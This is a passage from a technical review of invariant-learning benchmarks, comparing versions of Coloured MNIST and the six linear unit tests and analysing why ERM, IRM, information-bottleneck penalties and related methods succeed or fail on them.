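In the original recipe, colour copies the label *after* the noise has been added, so it carries information about the label that shape lacks. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the invariant features of such a dataset partially informative. With **fully informative invariant features**, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once the invariant features are known. If Φ*(X) stands for the invariant features of an input X, the condition is

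Y ⊥ X | Φ*(X) in every environment

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The condition allows label noise, and Coloured MNIST would meet it if colour copied the preliminary label.

Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people have fully informative invariant features, because an annotator labelling a photograph of an animal looks at the animal, not the grass behind it. They make an exception for blurred photographs, where the background may influence the annotator's decision. If they are right, the original Coloured MNIST represents the less common case.

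They compare two versions. AC-CMNIST (for "anti-causal") follows the original recipe. CS-CMNIST (for "covariate shift") has ten classes, one per digit, no label noise, and a colour for each class. In one training environment every image has the colour of its class. In the other, one image in ten gets a random colour instead, and at test every image does. If the random colour can be any of the ten, colour matches the digit in 95.5% of the training images and 10% of the test images. (These figures, like others below that no source reports, are calculated from the published recipes and tables.)

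*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization? A Sample Complexity Perspective* (2021) had earlier tried a two-class form of CS-CMNIST. Ahuja and colleagues report that IRM clearly beat ERM on the original Coloured MNIST but did no better than ERM on this version. Their ten-class results agree with this. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. IB-ERM and IB-IRM are ERM and IRM with an added penalty, explained below.

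| Method | AC-CMNIST, training-domain validation | AC-CMNIST, test-domain selection | CS-CMNIST, training-domain validation | CS-CMNIST, test-domain selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.2 | 16.8 | 60.3 | 61.3 |
| IRM | 16.5 | 67.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| IB-ERM | 17.7 | 50.2 | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| IB-IRM | 18.4 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 71.9 |

The model selection rule changes IRM's score by 50 points on AC-CMNIST and by less than one point on CS-CMNIST. CS-CMNIST has no label noise, so shape predicts the label better than colour does in both training and test data, and selecting by validation accuracy no longer leads to models that rely on colour.

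IB-ERM scores 50.2% on AC-CMNIST, which is what a network would get by giving every image the same answer. Such a network beats one that follows colour, so test-domain selection would pick it. The 33-point lead over ERM therefore probably comes from a penalty strong enough to stop the network from learning anything.

IRM's failure on CS-CMNIST has a different cause, which Ahuja and colleagues explain using an example with two bits. The invariant bit equals the label, and the spurious bit equals the invariant bit with a probability that varies between environments. A classifier gives the bits the weights w_inv and w_spu, and answers 1 if the weighted sum is at least half of w_inv + w_spu. If w_inv is larger than |w_spu|, the classifier makes no errors in any training environment. No classifier can do better, so it satisfies IRM's constraint even if w_spu is not zero, and would still satisfy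 it if training environments were added.

Some of these classifiers still depend on the spurious feature. With w_inv = 1 and w_spu = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. If the spurious feature were −1 at test, an input with label 1 would score only 0.5, and the classifier would misclassify it.

One way to choose among such classifiers is the information bottleneck, which favours features that carry as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the label. If the two bits agree 90% of the time, together they have an entropy (a measure of information) of about 1.02 nats, while the invariant bit alone has 0.69. Entropy is hard to minimise directly, so IB-IRM adds a penalty on the variance of the features, γ · Var(Φ), to the IRMv1 objective, and IB-ERM adds it to the ordinary training loss. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so reducing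 the variance lowers an upper bound on the entropy.

The added penalty raises accuracy on CS-CMNIST by more than ten points, but IB-ERM closes only about 30% of the gap between ERM and the oracle model, which scored 99.0%. Ahuja and colleagues describe IB-ERM as close to the oracle on datasets with fully informative invariant features, which is not true of this one.

Their theory doesn't quite explain ERM's failure either. They prove that, for linear classifiers, ERM and IRM both succeed if the training data cover every combination of invariant and spurious features that can occur at test time. CS-CMNIST seems to meet this condition, because its second training environment contains about 2,000 randomly coloured images, or about 20 for each of the 100 pairings of digit and colour. But the theorem is about the best possible solution, whereas a real network has to learn from those few images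 in a limited number of steps. Their result for the two-bit problem supports this explanation, since ERM's ratio of spurious to invariant weight is still at least 0.09 by the time IB-ERM's has fallen to 0.001.

AC-CMNIST shows that the information bottleneck cannot replace comparing environments, and sometimes using both is not enough. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) constructs a problem in which the invariant feature takes six values (±2, ±3 and ±4) and its sign determines the label. The spurious feature takes only two values in each training environment, and they also separate the labels perfectly. IB-IRM selects the spurious feature because it carries less information (1 bit, compared with 2.6 bits for the invariant feature). The spurious feature's sign reverses at test time, so every prediction is wrong.

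CS-CMNIST avoids this problem only because some training images are coloured at random. If every training image had the colour of its class, colour would predict the class perfectly in both environments, and comparing the environments would give no reason to reject it as a predictor.

The two versions also differ in label noise, number of classes, strength of the colour cue, test colouring and network, so the difference between ERM's 17% and 60% doesn't isolate the effect of how colour arises. The cleanest comparison would keep the original recipe but copy colour from the preliminary label. ERM should then learn to use shape, however, leaving IRM with nothing to correct.

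### When colour really does affect the label

All the versions so far are based on the assumption that a good model should ignore colour. Slavutsky and Blei (2026) drop that assumption in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*. They have in mind cases such as X-rays, where the same image can correctly receive different labels at hospitals that apply different diagnostic criteria.

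In their Coloured MNIST, colour 1 appears on five eighths of the even digits and three eighths of the odd ones, in every environment. The probability of label 1 then depends on parity, colour and environment:

- even digits: a + r in colour 1, a − r in colour 0
- odd digits: b + r in colour 1, b − r in colour 0

a and b set the effect of parity, and r sets the effect of colour. The training environments have r = 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. During testing, r is 0.15, 0, −0.10, −0.15 or −0.20.

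Ignoring colour does not produce an invariant predictor here, because the relation between parity and label also changes with r. Averaging over the two colours gives label 1 a probability of a + r/4 for even digits and b − r/4 for odd digits.

The values of a and b determine whether a model loses accuracy by ignoring colour. If a is 0.25 and b is 0.75, parity determines the more likely label at every value of r in the experiment, and colour affects only how confident a model should be. If a is 0.4 and r is 0.15, an even digit in colour 1 has label 1 with probability 55%. A model that uses colour is then about 6 points more accurate on even digits than one that always predicts 0. But if r changes to −0.15 and the model keeps the same rule, it does 31 points worse than the model that always predicts 0.

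Slavutsky and Blei propose a network that adds a random shift to its output for each training environment, estimates how much these shifts vary, and averages over them when predicting in a new environment. In every test environment, the network came closer to the best achievable accuracy than ERM, IRM, V-REx or a method that penalises poor calibration. They attribute this to the network keeping useful information about colour without relying on it too much.

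The paper's result is clearer than its explanation. The random shift moves the predictions for all images in an environment in the same direction, whereas changing r raises the probability of label 1 for one colour and lowers it for the other, so the model does not represent this effect. The environments with negative r also fit the paper's theory poorly, because it assumes that training and test environments come from the same population.

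Slavutsky and Blei also test a "spurious regime", in which the label depends on parity alone. The name is questionable, because colour has the same link to parity in every environment. If parity's link to the label is also fixed, then colour's link to the label must be too. Colour would then be redundant, but not spurious in the sense that its link to the label changes between environments.

### What the cue looks like

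Colouring the digit is a convenient way to add a cue, but not the only one. Bae and colleagues added a small patch in a corner of the image, and other versions colour the background instead of the digit. A patch can have exactly the same statistical relation to the label as a colour, so replacing one with the other isolates the effect of how easily a network detects the cue.

Some theories of invariant learning leave this out deliberately. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, assume that the network has already identified the features and ask how much weight training will give to each. A cue's appearance then plays no role. In their simplest model, one type of penalty removes a feature completely once its strength exceeds

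λ_c = (a²/μ − μ) / γ

Here a is the feature's correlation with the label, μ is the weight decay (which discourages large weights) and γ measures how much a change of environment affects the feature. However strong this penalty is, it never removes a feature with γ = 0. Removing a spurious feature takes a stronger penalty if the feature predicts the label better or varies less between environments. This agrees with the original Coloured MNIST, where IRMv1 needed a larger λ when the two colour-flip probabilities were closer together.

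Another type of penalty only shrinks the feature's weight, and no finite penalty strength brings it to zero. Wang and colleagues place IGA and the full form of CORAL in the first type and Fishr in the second. They report that controlled experiments, including one built from MNIST, support their predictions.

Earlier Coloured MNIST scores give mixed support for this classification. Adding IGA to Fishr raised its accuracy on the 0.9 environment, as one would expect if IGA can remove what Fishr only shrinks. But CORAL, which should also be able to remove a feature, did worse than Fishr in Chen and colleagues' comparison, probably because CORAL compares features without using labels and the mix of colours is the same in every environment. The classification describes how a penalty acts on a difference between environments, so it applies only when the penalty measures that difference.

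If a patch and a colour with the same statistics led to different scores, the difference would, under the theory, come from feature discovery or optimisation. Colour is probably among the easiest cues to discover, since it is visible in almost any pixel of the digit.

### Shifting more than one thing

Coloured MNIST reverses the correlation between colour and label at test by changing only the sizes of the four groups defined by label and colour. The digits within each group have the same distribution in training and at test, because colour depends only on the label. For example, green digits with label 1 make up 7.5% of the pooled training data and 45% of the test data.

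Group DRO handles this kind of change by minimising the loss in the worst group, provided that it is given each image's group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that it offers no protection if the images within a group also change. Small groups are especially vulnerable, because their few training examples may represent them badly.

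Combining colour with rotation would create both kinds of change. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* argues that when environments differ in several ways, requiring the same features to be invariant in all of them may be too strict. If a method matches the distribution of features given the label for every pair of training environments, each new environment adds more pairs to match. The paper proves that, when the matching is exact, adding environments can only reduce the features' information about the label or leave it unchanged. It also reports that test accuracy rises and then falls as the number of training environments grows.

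That loss of information is not necessarily harmful. If the pooled training data of the original Coloured MNIST counted as one environment, a model could use both colour and shape, which together carry 0.49 bits of information about the label. Splitting the data into the two original environments forces the method to discard colour, which leaves only 0.19 bits, but accuracy in the 0.9 environment could rise from 10% to 75%. The decline in the experiment may also be partly due to the training budget, which stayed fixed while the number of environments grew.

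The paper's alternative is a network of several experts, each of which has to be invariant only across the environments it serves. On a dataset with both colour and rotation, an expert could still use colour to predict the label if it served only environments with the same colour correlation, even if their rotation angles differed. Using colour would help if the test environment had a similar correlation and hurt if the correlation were reversed.

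In the ColoredRotatedMNIST dataset from *Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model has to predict a digit's rotation angle instead of ignoring it. Background colour is the false cue because each colour mostly appears with a particular range of angles. The test set contains all combinations of colour and angle equally often, so the correlation is absent there rather than reversed.

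To compare continuous and categorical targets, Xu and colleagues built two matched tasks with red, blue and green backgrounds. In one, the model identifies a digit from 1 to 9, and in the other it predicts the angle of a rotated 2. The training data pair colours and targets in the same way in both tasks. When a digit was unusual for its background colour, the model tended to classify it correctly either almost always or almost never. In the angle task, the error grew smoothly as the angle moved further from the colour's usual range.

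Part of this contrast follows from how the two tasks measure error. A model that ignored the digit and always predicted the middle of the colour's usual range of angles would be off by the true angle's distance from that middle, so it would show graded errors without having learned anything about rotation. However, ERM's errors on ColoredRotatedMNIST were not a simple function of distance or of the amount of data. Its errors on rare combinations of colour and angle ranged from low to very high.

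Xu and colleagues use this continuity in their remedy. They give more weight to training images from rare combinations. When estimating how rare a combination is, they also give partial credit for images at nearby angles and images in colours with a similar range of angles. The method requires the colour of every training image, whereas IRM requires only the environment each image came from.

### One name for several datasets

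Papers that report results on "Coloured MNIST" may use any of these recipes. The table compares five uses of the name. "Match" is the share of images whose colour agrees with their label.

| Version | Classes | Label noise | Training environments | Test environment | Data used to choose settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Arjovsky and colleagues) | 2 | 25% | match 80% and 90% | match 10% | training and test environments |
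| AC-CMNIST (Ahuja and colleagues) | 2 | 25% | match 80% and 90% | match 10% | test environment, in the main results |
| DomainBed | 2 | 25% | two of 80%, 90% and 10% | the remaining one, in turn | depends on the selection rule |
| CS-CMNIST (Ahuja and colleagues) | 10 | none | match 100% and 91% | match 10% | training environments, in the main results |
| Parity version (Slavutsky and Blei) | 2 | set by a, b and r | r = 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | r from −0.20 to 0.15 | not comparable, since the labels differ |

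The first two rows are directly comparable, and their scores agree closely. ERM got 17.1% in the original experiment and 16.8% in the later one, and IRM got 66.9% and 67.0%. DomainBed's results on the 0.9 environment can be compared with these only if they come from test-domain selection, and even then the networks and tuning budgets differ. DomainBed's average over three environments is a different quantity. IRM scored 65.2% on the 0.9 environment, below its original 66.9%, although its average was 70.2%.

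CS-CMNIST has ten classes rather than two, so its scores can't be compared with any of these. A 10% match between colour and label means that colour is reversed with two classes but random with ten. Guessing gives 50% accuracy with two classes and 10% with ten. IB-IRM scores higher on CS-CMNIST (71.8%) than on AC-CMNIST (67.7%), yet it is 27 points below the oracle model on CS-CMNIST and less than 3 points below it on AC-CMNIST.

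In the parity version, the best accuracy a model can reach while ignoring colour changes with r, because r affects how accurately parity predicts the label. Slavutsky and Blei therefore report the distance from the best achievable accuracy in each environment. This distance can rank methods within their experiment but cannot be compared with a raw accuracy from another version.

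## The six linear unit tests

A score on Coloured MNIST depends on both how well a network recognises digits and whether it ignores colour. The linear unit tests involve no digit recognition. Aubin and colleagues sampled ten numbers for each data point from known equations and limited the model to a weighted sum of those numbers. These problems are small enough that a researcher can work out the best possible error on paper, and often also why a method fails to reach it.

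### The common set-up

Five of the ten features are invariant and five are spurious. Each of the three training environments has 10,000 data points. Example 1 is a regression problem scored by mean squared error, while Examples 2 and 3 are two-class problems scored by the share of wrong answers. The other three tests (1s, 2s and 3s) are scrambled versions of these, in which a fixed random rotation mixes the ten features.

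The test data come from the same three environments, but each data point receives the spurious features of another data point, picked at random from the same environment. It keeps its own label and invariant features. The spurious features have the same distribution as before, but within each environment they no longer carry information about the label.

This removes the false correlation, whereas Coloured MNIST reverses it. A model that follows only the spurious features of a unit test therefore does about as well as guessing, instead of far worse. Take two equally common classes and a spurious feature that identifies the class perfectly in training. On the measures from *OoD-Bench*, shuffling that feature is a correlation shift of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for Coloured MNIST, and the diversity shift is 0 in both cases. (These figures, like others below that no source reports, are calculated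 from the published equations and tables.)

The milder shift makes a failure harder to diagnose. A test error of 0.5 on Example 3 could come from a classifier that relies entirely on the spurious features or from one that has learned nothing. They can be told apart by their training error, which is close to zero for the first and 0.5 for the second.

The reference score comes from a model labelled "Oracle" in the result tables. According to Ahuja and colleagues, who reran the tests with the released code, this model trains on data whose spurious features have been shuffled, so relying on them doesn't help.

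### Example 1: regression from causes and effects

In Example 1, some features are causes of the target and others are effects of it. For environment e, the equations are:

x_inv ~ N(0, σ_e²)

h ~ N(W₁·x_inv, σ_e²)

x_spu ~ N(W₂·h, 1)

y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅

N(m, v) is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v. The vectors x_inv, h and x_spu each have five values. The model is given x_inv and x_spu but not h. The random matrices W₁ and W₂ are the same in every environment, and only the noise level σ_e changes.

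This is a larger version of the regression from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. The original has only one cause and one effect, so it is easy to see which coefficients depend on the environment. The table gives its coefficients for noise variances of 10 and 20.

| Features in the regression | Coefficient on | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 only | X1 | 1 | 1 |
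| X2 only | X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | X1 | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| X1 and X2 | X2 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments. The coefficients on X2, the effect, change by less than 5%, so a method has to detect a small difference to reject X2.

The changing noise also makes two older approaches fail. Domain adaptation would reject the cause because the distribution of X1 changes with σ². Invariant causal prediction looks for a set of features whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment. The errors of the correct regression have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so it would also reject the cause.

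Shuffling X2 at test time is a milder shift than fixing X2 at one million, but ERM still does worse than always predicting zero. Its mean squared error on shuffled data is about 55, compared with 30 for predicting zero and 15 for the X1 predictor.

For the ten-feature version, Ahuja and colleagues list the three values of σ_e² as 0.1, 1.5 and 2.0 and multiply y by 0.2, but their results don't match this description. Even a model that knows W₁ exactly cannot predict the noise in the five values of h from their causes, so its error is at least 5σ_e². If 0.1, 1.5 and 2.0 are standard deviations, this minimum is 0.05, 11.25 and 20 in the three environments, or 10.43 on average, and the measured Oracle error was 10.42. If they are variances, the average is 6.0. Multiplying y by 0.2 would make either average 25 times smaller. The code therefore almost certainly treats the numbers as standard deviations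 and adds up the five values without rescaling them.

ERM's average error in the rerun was 13.36, 28% above the Oracle's, and IRMv1's was 11.15, 7% above the Oracle's. IRMv1 therefore closed three quarters of the gap between ERM and the Oracle. That gap is much smaller than in the one-dimensional version, where ERM's error is 3.7 times that of the X1 predictor. This is partly because Example 1 has lower noise, which makes the effects less useful in training. With Example 1's noise levels, the one-dimensional ratio would be 2.6. The random matrices presumably account for the rest of the difference.

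IRMv1 does well here even though there are too few environments to identify the causes. Each environment adds one zero-gradient condition, and two of these were enough to determine the two weights of the one-dimensional problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that with d weights and m environments, the set of linear predictors satisfying every condition generally has at least d − m dimensions. With ten weights and three environments, that means at least seven. Many predictors therefore satisfy the penalty, and the choice among them depends on training error, though they may all use effects to some degree. The general guarantee for IRM in linear regression, as Ahuja and colleagues restate it, requires more than 2d environments, which would be more than 20 here.

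### Example 2: cows and camels

Example 2 turns the story of the cow on the beach into numbers:

1. A data point is a cow with probability s_e and a camel otherwise.
2. The animal stands on its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels, with probability p_e.
3. The five invariant features are 0.01 × (1 + noise) for a cow and 0.01 × (−1 + noise) for a camel.
4. The five spurious features are 1 + noise for grass and −1 + noise for sand.
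5. The label is 1 if the invariant features add up to more than zero, and 0 otherwise.

In practice, the noise is too small to make a cow's features sum to less than zero, so the label depends only on the animal.

Because of the factor of 0.01, a weight on an animal feature must be 100 times as large as one on a background feature to have the same effect on the output. A linear model that starts with small weights therefore learns the background first. The table shows the accuracy of predictions from the background alone.

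| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cows, s_e | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Usual background, p_e | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Share of grass | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Error of background alone, training | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Error of background alone, test | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

To get the last row, let g be the share of grass. After the shuffle, the background no longer depends on the animal, so a classifier that predicts "cow" for grass misclassifies a share g(1 − s) + (1 − g)s of the data. In the first environment this is 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.68 × 0.30 = 0.428.

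Aubin and colleagues report errors of about 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42 for most of the methods they tested, so those methods had learned the background and almost nothing else. The error of 0.42 is slightly better than guessing only because grass is common where cows are common. The three errors average 0.45, the same error Ahuja and colleagues measured for IRMv1.

In this test, the animal features predict the label perfectly, while the background predicts it wrongly on 3% of the training data. The correct classifier has the lowest possible training loss and no IRMv1 penalty, so it minimises both the ERM objective and, at every value of λ, the IRMv1 objective. On Coloured MNIST, by contrast, the wrong feature gives a lower training loss than the right one.

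The training data also contain enough information to find it. About 900 of the 30,000 training animals stand on the wrong background. The test data contain the same four combinations of animal and background in different proportions, so a linear classifier that gets all four right in training will also get them right at test. By a theorem of Ahuja and colleagues, this coverage should be enough for both ERM and IRM to succeed, yet they attribute the two methods' failure on this problem to its fully informative invariant features.

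That leaves optimisation as the likely cause. A background-only classifier fits the pooled training data best when its log-odds are about ±3.5 (97% confidence). To classify the 900 exceptions correctly, the animal features have to contribute more than 3.5 in the opposite direction, so each of their five weights has to grow to about 70 unless the background weights shrink.

The released implementation trains with Adam, an optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. A weight would need about 70,000 steps to reach 70 at a learning rate of 0.001, and about 7,000 at 0.01. Weight decay would slow its growth further. ERM was similarly slow to drop the spurious feature in the two-bit problem of Ahuja and colleagues.

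Example 2 therefore partly tests training settings. In *Enhancing Unit-tests for Invariance Discovery*, De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo found that established algorithms could solve one of the original problems with better hyperparameter tuning alone. On this analysis, that problem is most likely Example 2.

### Example 3: a small invariant margin

In Example 3, the two classes are equally common. With the label y written as +1 or −1, the features are:

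x_inv = y·γ + noise

x_spu = y·μ_e + noise

γ is 0.1 in each of its five coordinates and is the same in every environment. μ_e is a random vector, drawn once for each environment from a Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate. The class means therefore lie about 0.22 from the best boundary in the invariant features, but typically more than 2 from the best boundary in the spurious ones. Within any one environment, the spurious features are by far the better guide, but they point in a different direction in each.

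This looks like a clear case for invariant learning, but three environments are too few. Consider a predictor that uses only the spurious features, with weights w. For a data point with y = +1 in environment e, its average output is w·μ_e. The predictor will seem invariant if this average is the same everywhere:

w·μ_e = c for every training environment e

The noise level is the same in all environments, so if these equations hold, each class has the same output distribution in every environment. The output's relation to the label doesn't change, so it would satisfy the constraint in full IRM.

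Each environment contributes one equation. The unknowns are the d_spu weights and the constant c, so five spurious features give six unknowns. With three environments, the solutions form a three-dimensional set, and all of them are false invariant features. It takes six environments, or d_spu + 1 in general, to make w = 0 the only solution.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) give the exact condition in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*: no μ_e may be an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum whose weights add up to one). They credit the result that IRM needs d_spu + 1 environments to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, which proved it for a similar Gaussian problem.

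The false features are harmful because they usually predict the label better than the real ones. The table shows the median distance from the class means to the boundary for the best false feature, taken over random draws of μ_e.

| Training environments | Dimensions of the solution set | Distance for the best false feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.30 |
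| 6 | 0 | none exists |

The corresponding distance for the invariant features is 0.22. With three environments, a method that looks for the most accurate invariant predictor will therefore normally choose one that relies heavily on the spurious features. That predictor will be wrong about half the time after the shuffle. More data from the same three environments would not help, because the equations already use the exact value of each μ_e.

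ERM can fail even more easily, because it only needs w·μ_e to be positive in every environment, not equal across them. If the μ_e are random and there are five or fewer of them, some w always achieves this. With six environments such a w exists in 97% of draws, and with ten it exists in half of them. IRM's stricter condition should therefore start to help at six environments, well before spurious solutions for ERM become rare.

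The noise level determines what counts as a good score on Example 3. As printed, the noise has a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 0.32, so even the best classifier based on the invariant features would be wrong 24% of the time. If 0.1 is instead the standard deviation, that classifier's error is about 1.3%.

Aubin and colleagues report an Oracle error of 0.00, which rules out the printed variance. Ahuja and colleagues measured 0.01, as a standard deviation of 0.1 implies, and Wang and colleagues give σ = 0.1 in their description. Together with the Oracle score on Example 1, these results make it very likely that the code uses standard deviations where the paper prints variances. Anyone who rebuilt Example 3 from the printed equation would get a much harder problem and might blame a method for a 24% error that no classifier based on the invariant features could reduce.

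### Scrambling

In the plain versions, five of the input coordinates are invariant and five are spurious. A method could exploit this by examining the coordinates one at a time, or by trying all 1,024 subsets, as invariant causal prediction does. Real inputs are rarely separated this way. In photographs of cows, for example, the same pixel can show the animal in one image and the background in another.

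The scrambled versions replace the features z = (x_inv, x_spu) with

x = S·z

where S is a random rotation, the same for every environment and for the test data. The shuffle takes place before the rotation. Every coordinate of x now contains a little of all ten features, so selecting coordinates no longer helps.

Scrambling is a rotation, so it loses no information and preserves lengths and angles. Every linear predictor on z has a counterpart on x with the same outputs and a weight vector of the same length. Ordinary gradient descent starting from zero would therefore give equivalent results on both versions. If scores differ between a plain test and its scrambled version, some part of the training procedure depends on the choice of axes. Scrambling is still milder than the mixing in an image, because a single matrix can undo it.

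With three environments, scrambling turns Example 3 from a hard problem into one that cannot be solved from the training data alone. In the plain version, a method could use the fact that five coordinates have the same class means in every environment while the other five do not. After scrambling, the false invariant features are indistinguishable from the real ones, because both have constant class means across environments and the same noise. A method could find the real ones only with prior knowledge, for example that the invariant margin is small. A poor score on Example 3s with three environments is therefore no evidence against a method.

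### What the methods scored

Aubin and colleagues compared ERM with IRMv1, IGA and AND-mask, trying 20 hyperparameter settings and repeating the experiment 50 times. None of the three alternatives passed all six tests.

Ahuja and colleagues published errors averaged over the environments for ERM, IRMv1 and the Oracle, with three and with six training environments. The error is the mean squared error for Example 1 and the share of wrong answers for the others.

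| Test | ERM, 3 env. | IRMv1, 3 env. | Oracle, 3 env. | ERM, 6 env. | IRMv1, 6 env. | Oracle, 6 env. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 13.36 | 11.15 | 10.42 | 33.74 | 23.04 | 22.21 |
| Example 1s | 13.33 | 11.07 | 10.45 | 33.62 | 22.92 | 22.13 |
| Example 2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Example 2s | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
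| Example 3s | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

With three environments, IRMv1 beats ERM only on the regression problem. On Example 3 both are close to guessing, as the equation count predicts.

Scrambling changes little except for ERM on Example 2, where the error rises from 0.42 to 0.45 with three environments and from 0.37 to 0.46 with six. This is probably because Adam divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients. In the plain version, the steps for the animal weights are therefore as large as those for the background weights, although their gradients are much smaller. Scrambling rotates the inputs so that background gradients dominate every coordinate, and the scaling no longer helps the animal features. If so, ERM's small advantage in the plain version comes from the optimiser and is unrelated to invariance.

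IRMv1 uses the same optimiser but doesn't show the same advantage, possibly because of its penalty. The background's accuracy varies from 95% to 99% between environments, so the penalty discourages confident use of the background. A model that has not yet learned to use the animal features can lower the penalty by shrinking its outputs, without correcting its predictions.

AND-mask should be the method most sensitive to scrambling, because it decides separately for each weight whether to update it. In its strictest form, it updates a weight only if the gradient has the same sign in every environment. At the start of training on the unscrambled Example 3, the five invariant weights meet this condition. For a spurious weight, the gradient's sign depends on the sign of one coordinate of μ_e, and with three environments these random signs all match one time in four. At least one of the five spurious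 weights would therefore be updated in 76% of draws. With six environments this falls to 15%, so AND-mask should benefit greatly from more environments.

After scrambling, every weight acts on a mixture of features in which μ_e usually determines the sign, so nothing makes the filter let the invariant part through and block the rest. With six environments, it would usually block nearly everything.

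IGA has a different problem with Example 3, caused by its penalty on gradient differences between environments. Take a predictor that uses only the invariant features, and let r be the average probability it gives to the wrong label. The gradient for its spurious weights is −r·μ_e. Since μ_e varies between environments, the penalty is zero only if r is zero, which is impossible for this predictor because it makes some errors. A predictor based on a false invariant feature can be right and almost fully confident on the training data, which brings r and the penalty close to zero. With three environments, the penalty can therefore favour the wrong predictor.

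### More environments, more spurious features

Aubin and colleagues also ran two ablations, one varying the number of environments and the other the number of spurious dimensions. The equations suggest that each change should affect the three problems differently.

More environments help most on Example 3. In the table above, going from three environments to six lowers IRMv1's error from 0.48 to 0.14 and ERM's from 0.48 to 0.33. Six is the smallest number that rules out every false invariant feature, but IRMv1's error is still far from the Oracle's. The standard deviation of IRMv1's error is 0.18, larger than its average, which suggests that it came close to the Oracle in many repetitions and failed badly in others.

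One reason could be that six random vectors sometimes nearly satisfy the equations for a false feature. The penalty on such a feature would be small, and a finite λ might not be enough to remove the feature. Wang and colleagues ran the released implementations of ERM, IRMv1 and IGA with two to ten environments, and found that the methods needed more than six to match the Oracle on Examples 3 and 3s. The equation count therefore gives the minimum number of environments needed for success, but doesn't guarantee success.

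Adding environments did not reduce IRMv1's error on Example 2, which was 0.45 with three environments and 0.46 with six. This is consistent with an optimisation problem, since three environments already contain enough information to solve the task.

On Example 1, every method's error is higher with six environments than with three, including the Oracle's, because the added environments have noisier labels, as Ahuja and colleagues explain. Whether more environments help must therefore be judged by the gap between a method's error and the Oracle's, not by the raw error. IRMv1 closed 75% of the gap between ERM and the Oracle with three environments and 93% with six. The 93% is uncertain because the noise levels of the added environments are random and the Oracle's error had a standard deviation of 39, well above its mean of 22.

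Averages over environments are also hard to interpret on this problem. With three environments, the noisiest accounts for 64% of the Oracle's average error and the quietest for about 0.2%, so a method could double its error in the quietest environment without visibly changing the average.

Adding spurious dimensions to Example 3 should have the opposite effect from adding environments. Three environments are enough for one or two spurious features, but not for three or more. As the number of spurious features grows further, the false invariant features separate the classes better. With three environments, their median distance between the class means and the boundary is 0.39 for three spurious features, 0.89 for five and 1.56 for ten, while the distance for the invariant features stays at 0.22.

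The number of spurious features matters less in Example 2 than in Example 1. In Example 2, all the background features carry the same information, whether the animal stands on grass or sand, and a single one reveals this almost perfectly. Adding more can make the model learn the background sooner, but it doesn't make the background a better predictor of the animal. In Example 1, each added effect is another noisy reading of h. The noise partly averages out, so ERM should rely more on the effects as their number grows and lose more accuracy when they are shuffled.

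## What later methods and revisions showed on the linear tests

In 2021 no method came close to the Oracle on all six linear tests. For each test, some method has since come close, but no published method has done so on all six. The later work consists of two methods designed around particular examples, a theorem on the number of environments IRM needs, and two criticisms of the tests.

### A variance penalty for Example 2

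IB-ERM and IB-IRM, the information-bottleneck methods of Ahuja and colleagues, add the penalty γ · Var(Φ) to ERM and IRMv1 respectively. In the linear tests, Φ is the model's output. The penalty should help on Example 2 (cows and camels), where the animal features determine the label, but not on Example 1 (regression from causes and effects).

To see why it helps on Example 2, write the output as

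A · animal + B · background

where each variable is +1 or −1, and ignore the small noise within each group. A model that relies on the background must give large outputs of the wrong sign to the 3% of animals in the wrong place. With B = 0, every output is either +A or −A, always with the right sign. Any use of the background makes the outputs uneven, which adds variance without improving the predictions overall. For any γ above zero, the best solution has B = 0 exactly. (This result, like the other figures below that no source reports, follows from the published equations and tables by calculation.)

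The penalty also makes this solution easier to reach. Without it, each animal weight has to grow to about 70. At a learning rate of 0.001, that takes far more than the 10,000 training steps that Aubin and colleagues allow. With γ = 1, the best solution has A ≈ 0.22, so the animal weights only need to reach about 4.4, which takes roughly 4,400 steps.

In Example 1, the same penalty doesn't change the relative weights of causes and effects. Because the inputs have mean zero and the loss is the squared error, the penalty just divides every ERM weight by 1 + γ. In the regression with one cause and one effect, ERM weights them in a ratio of 1 to 15, and the ratio would be the same with the penalty at any γ.

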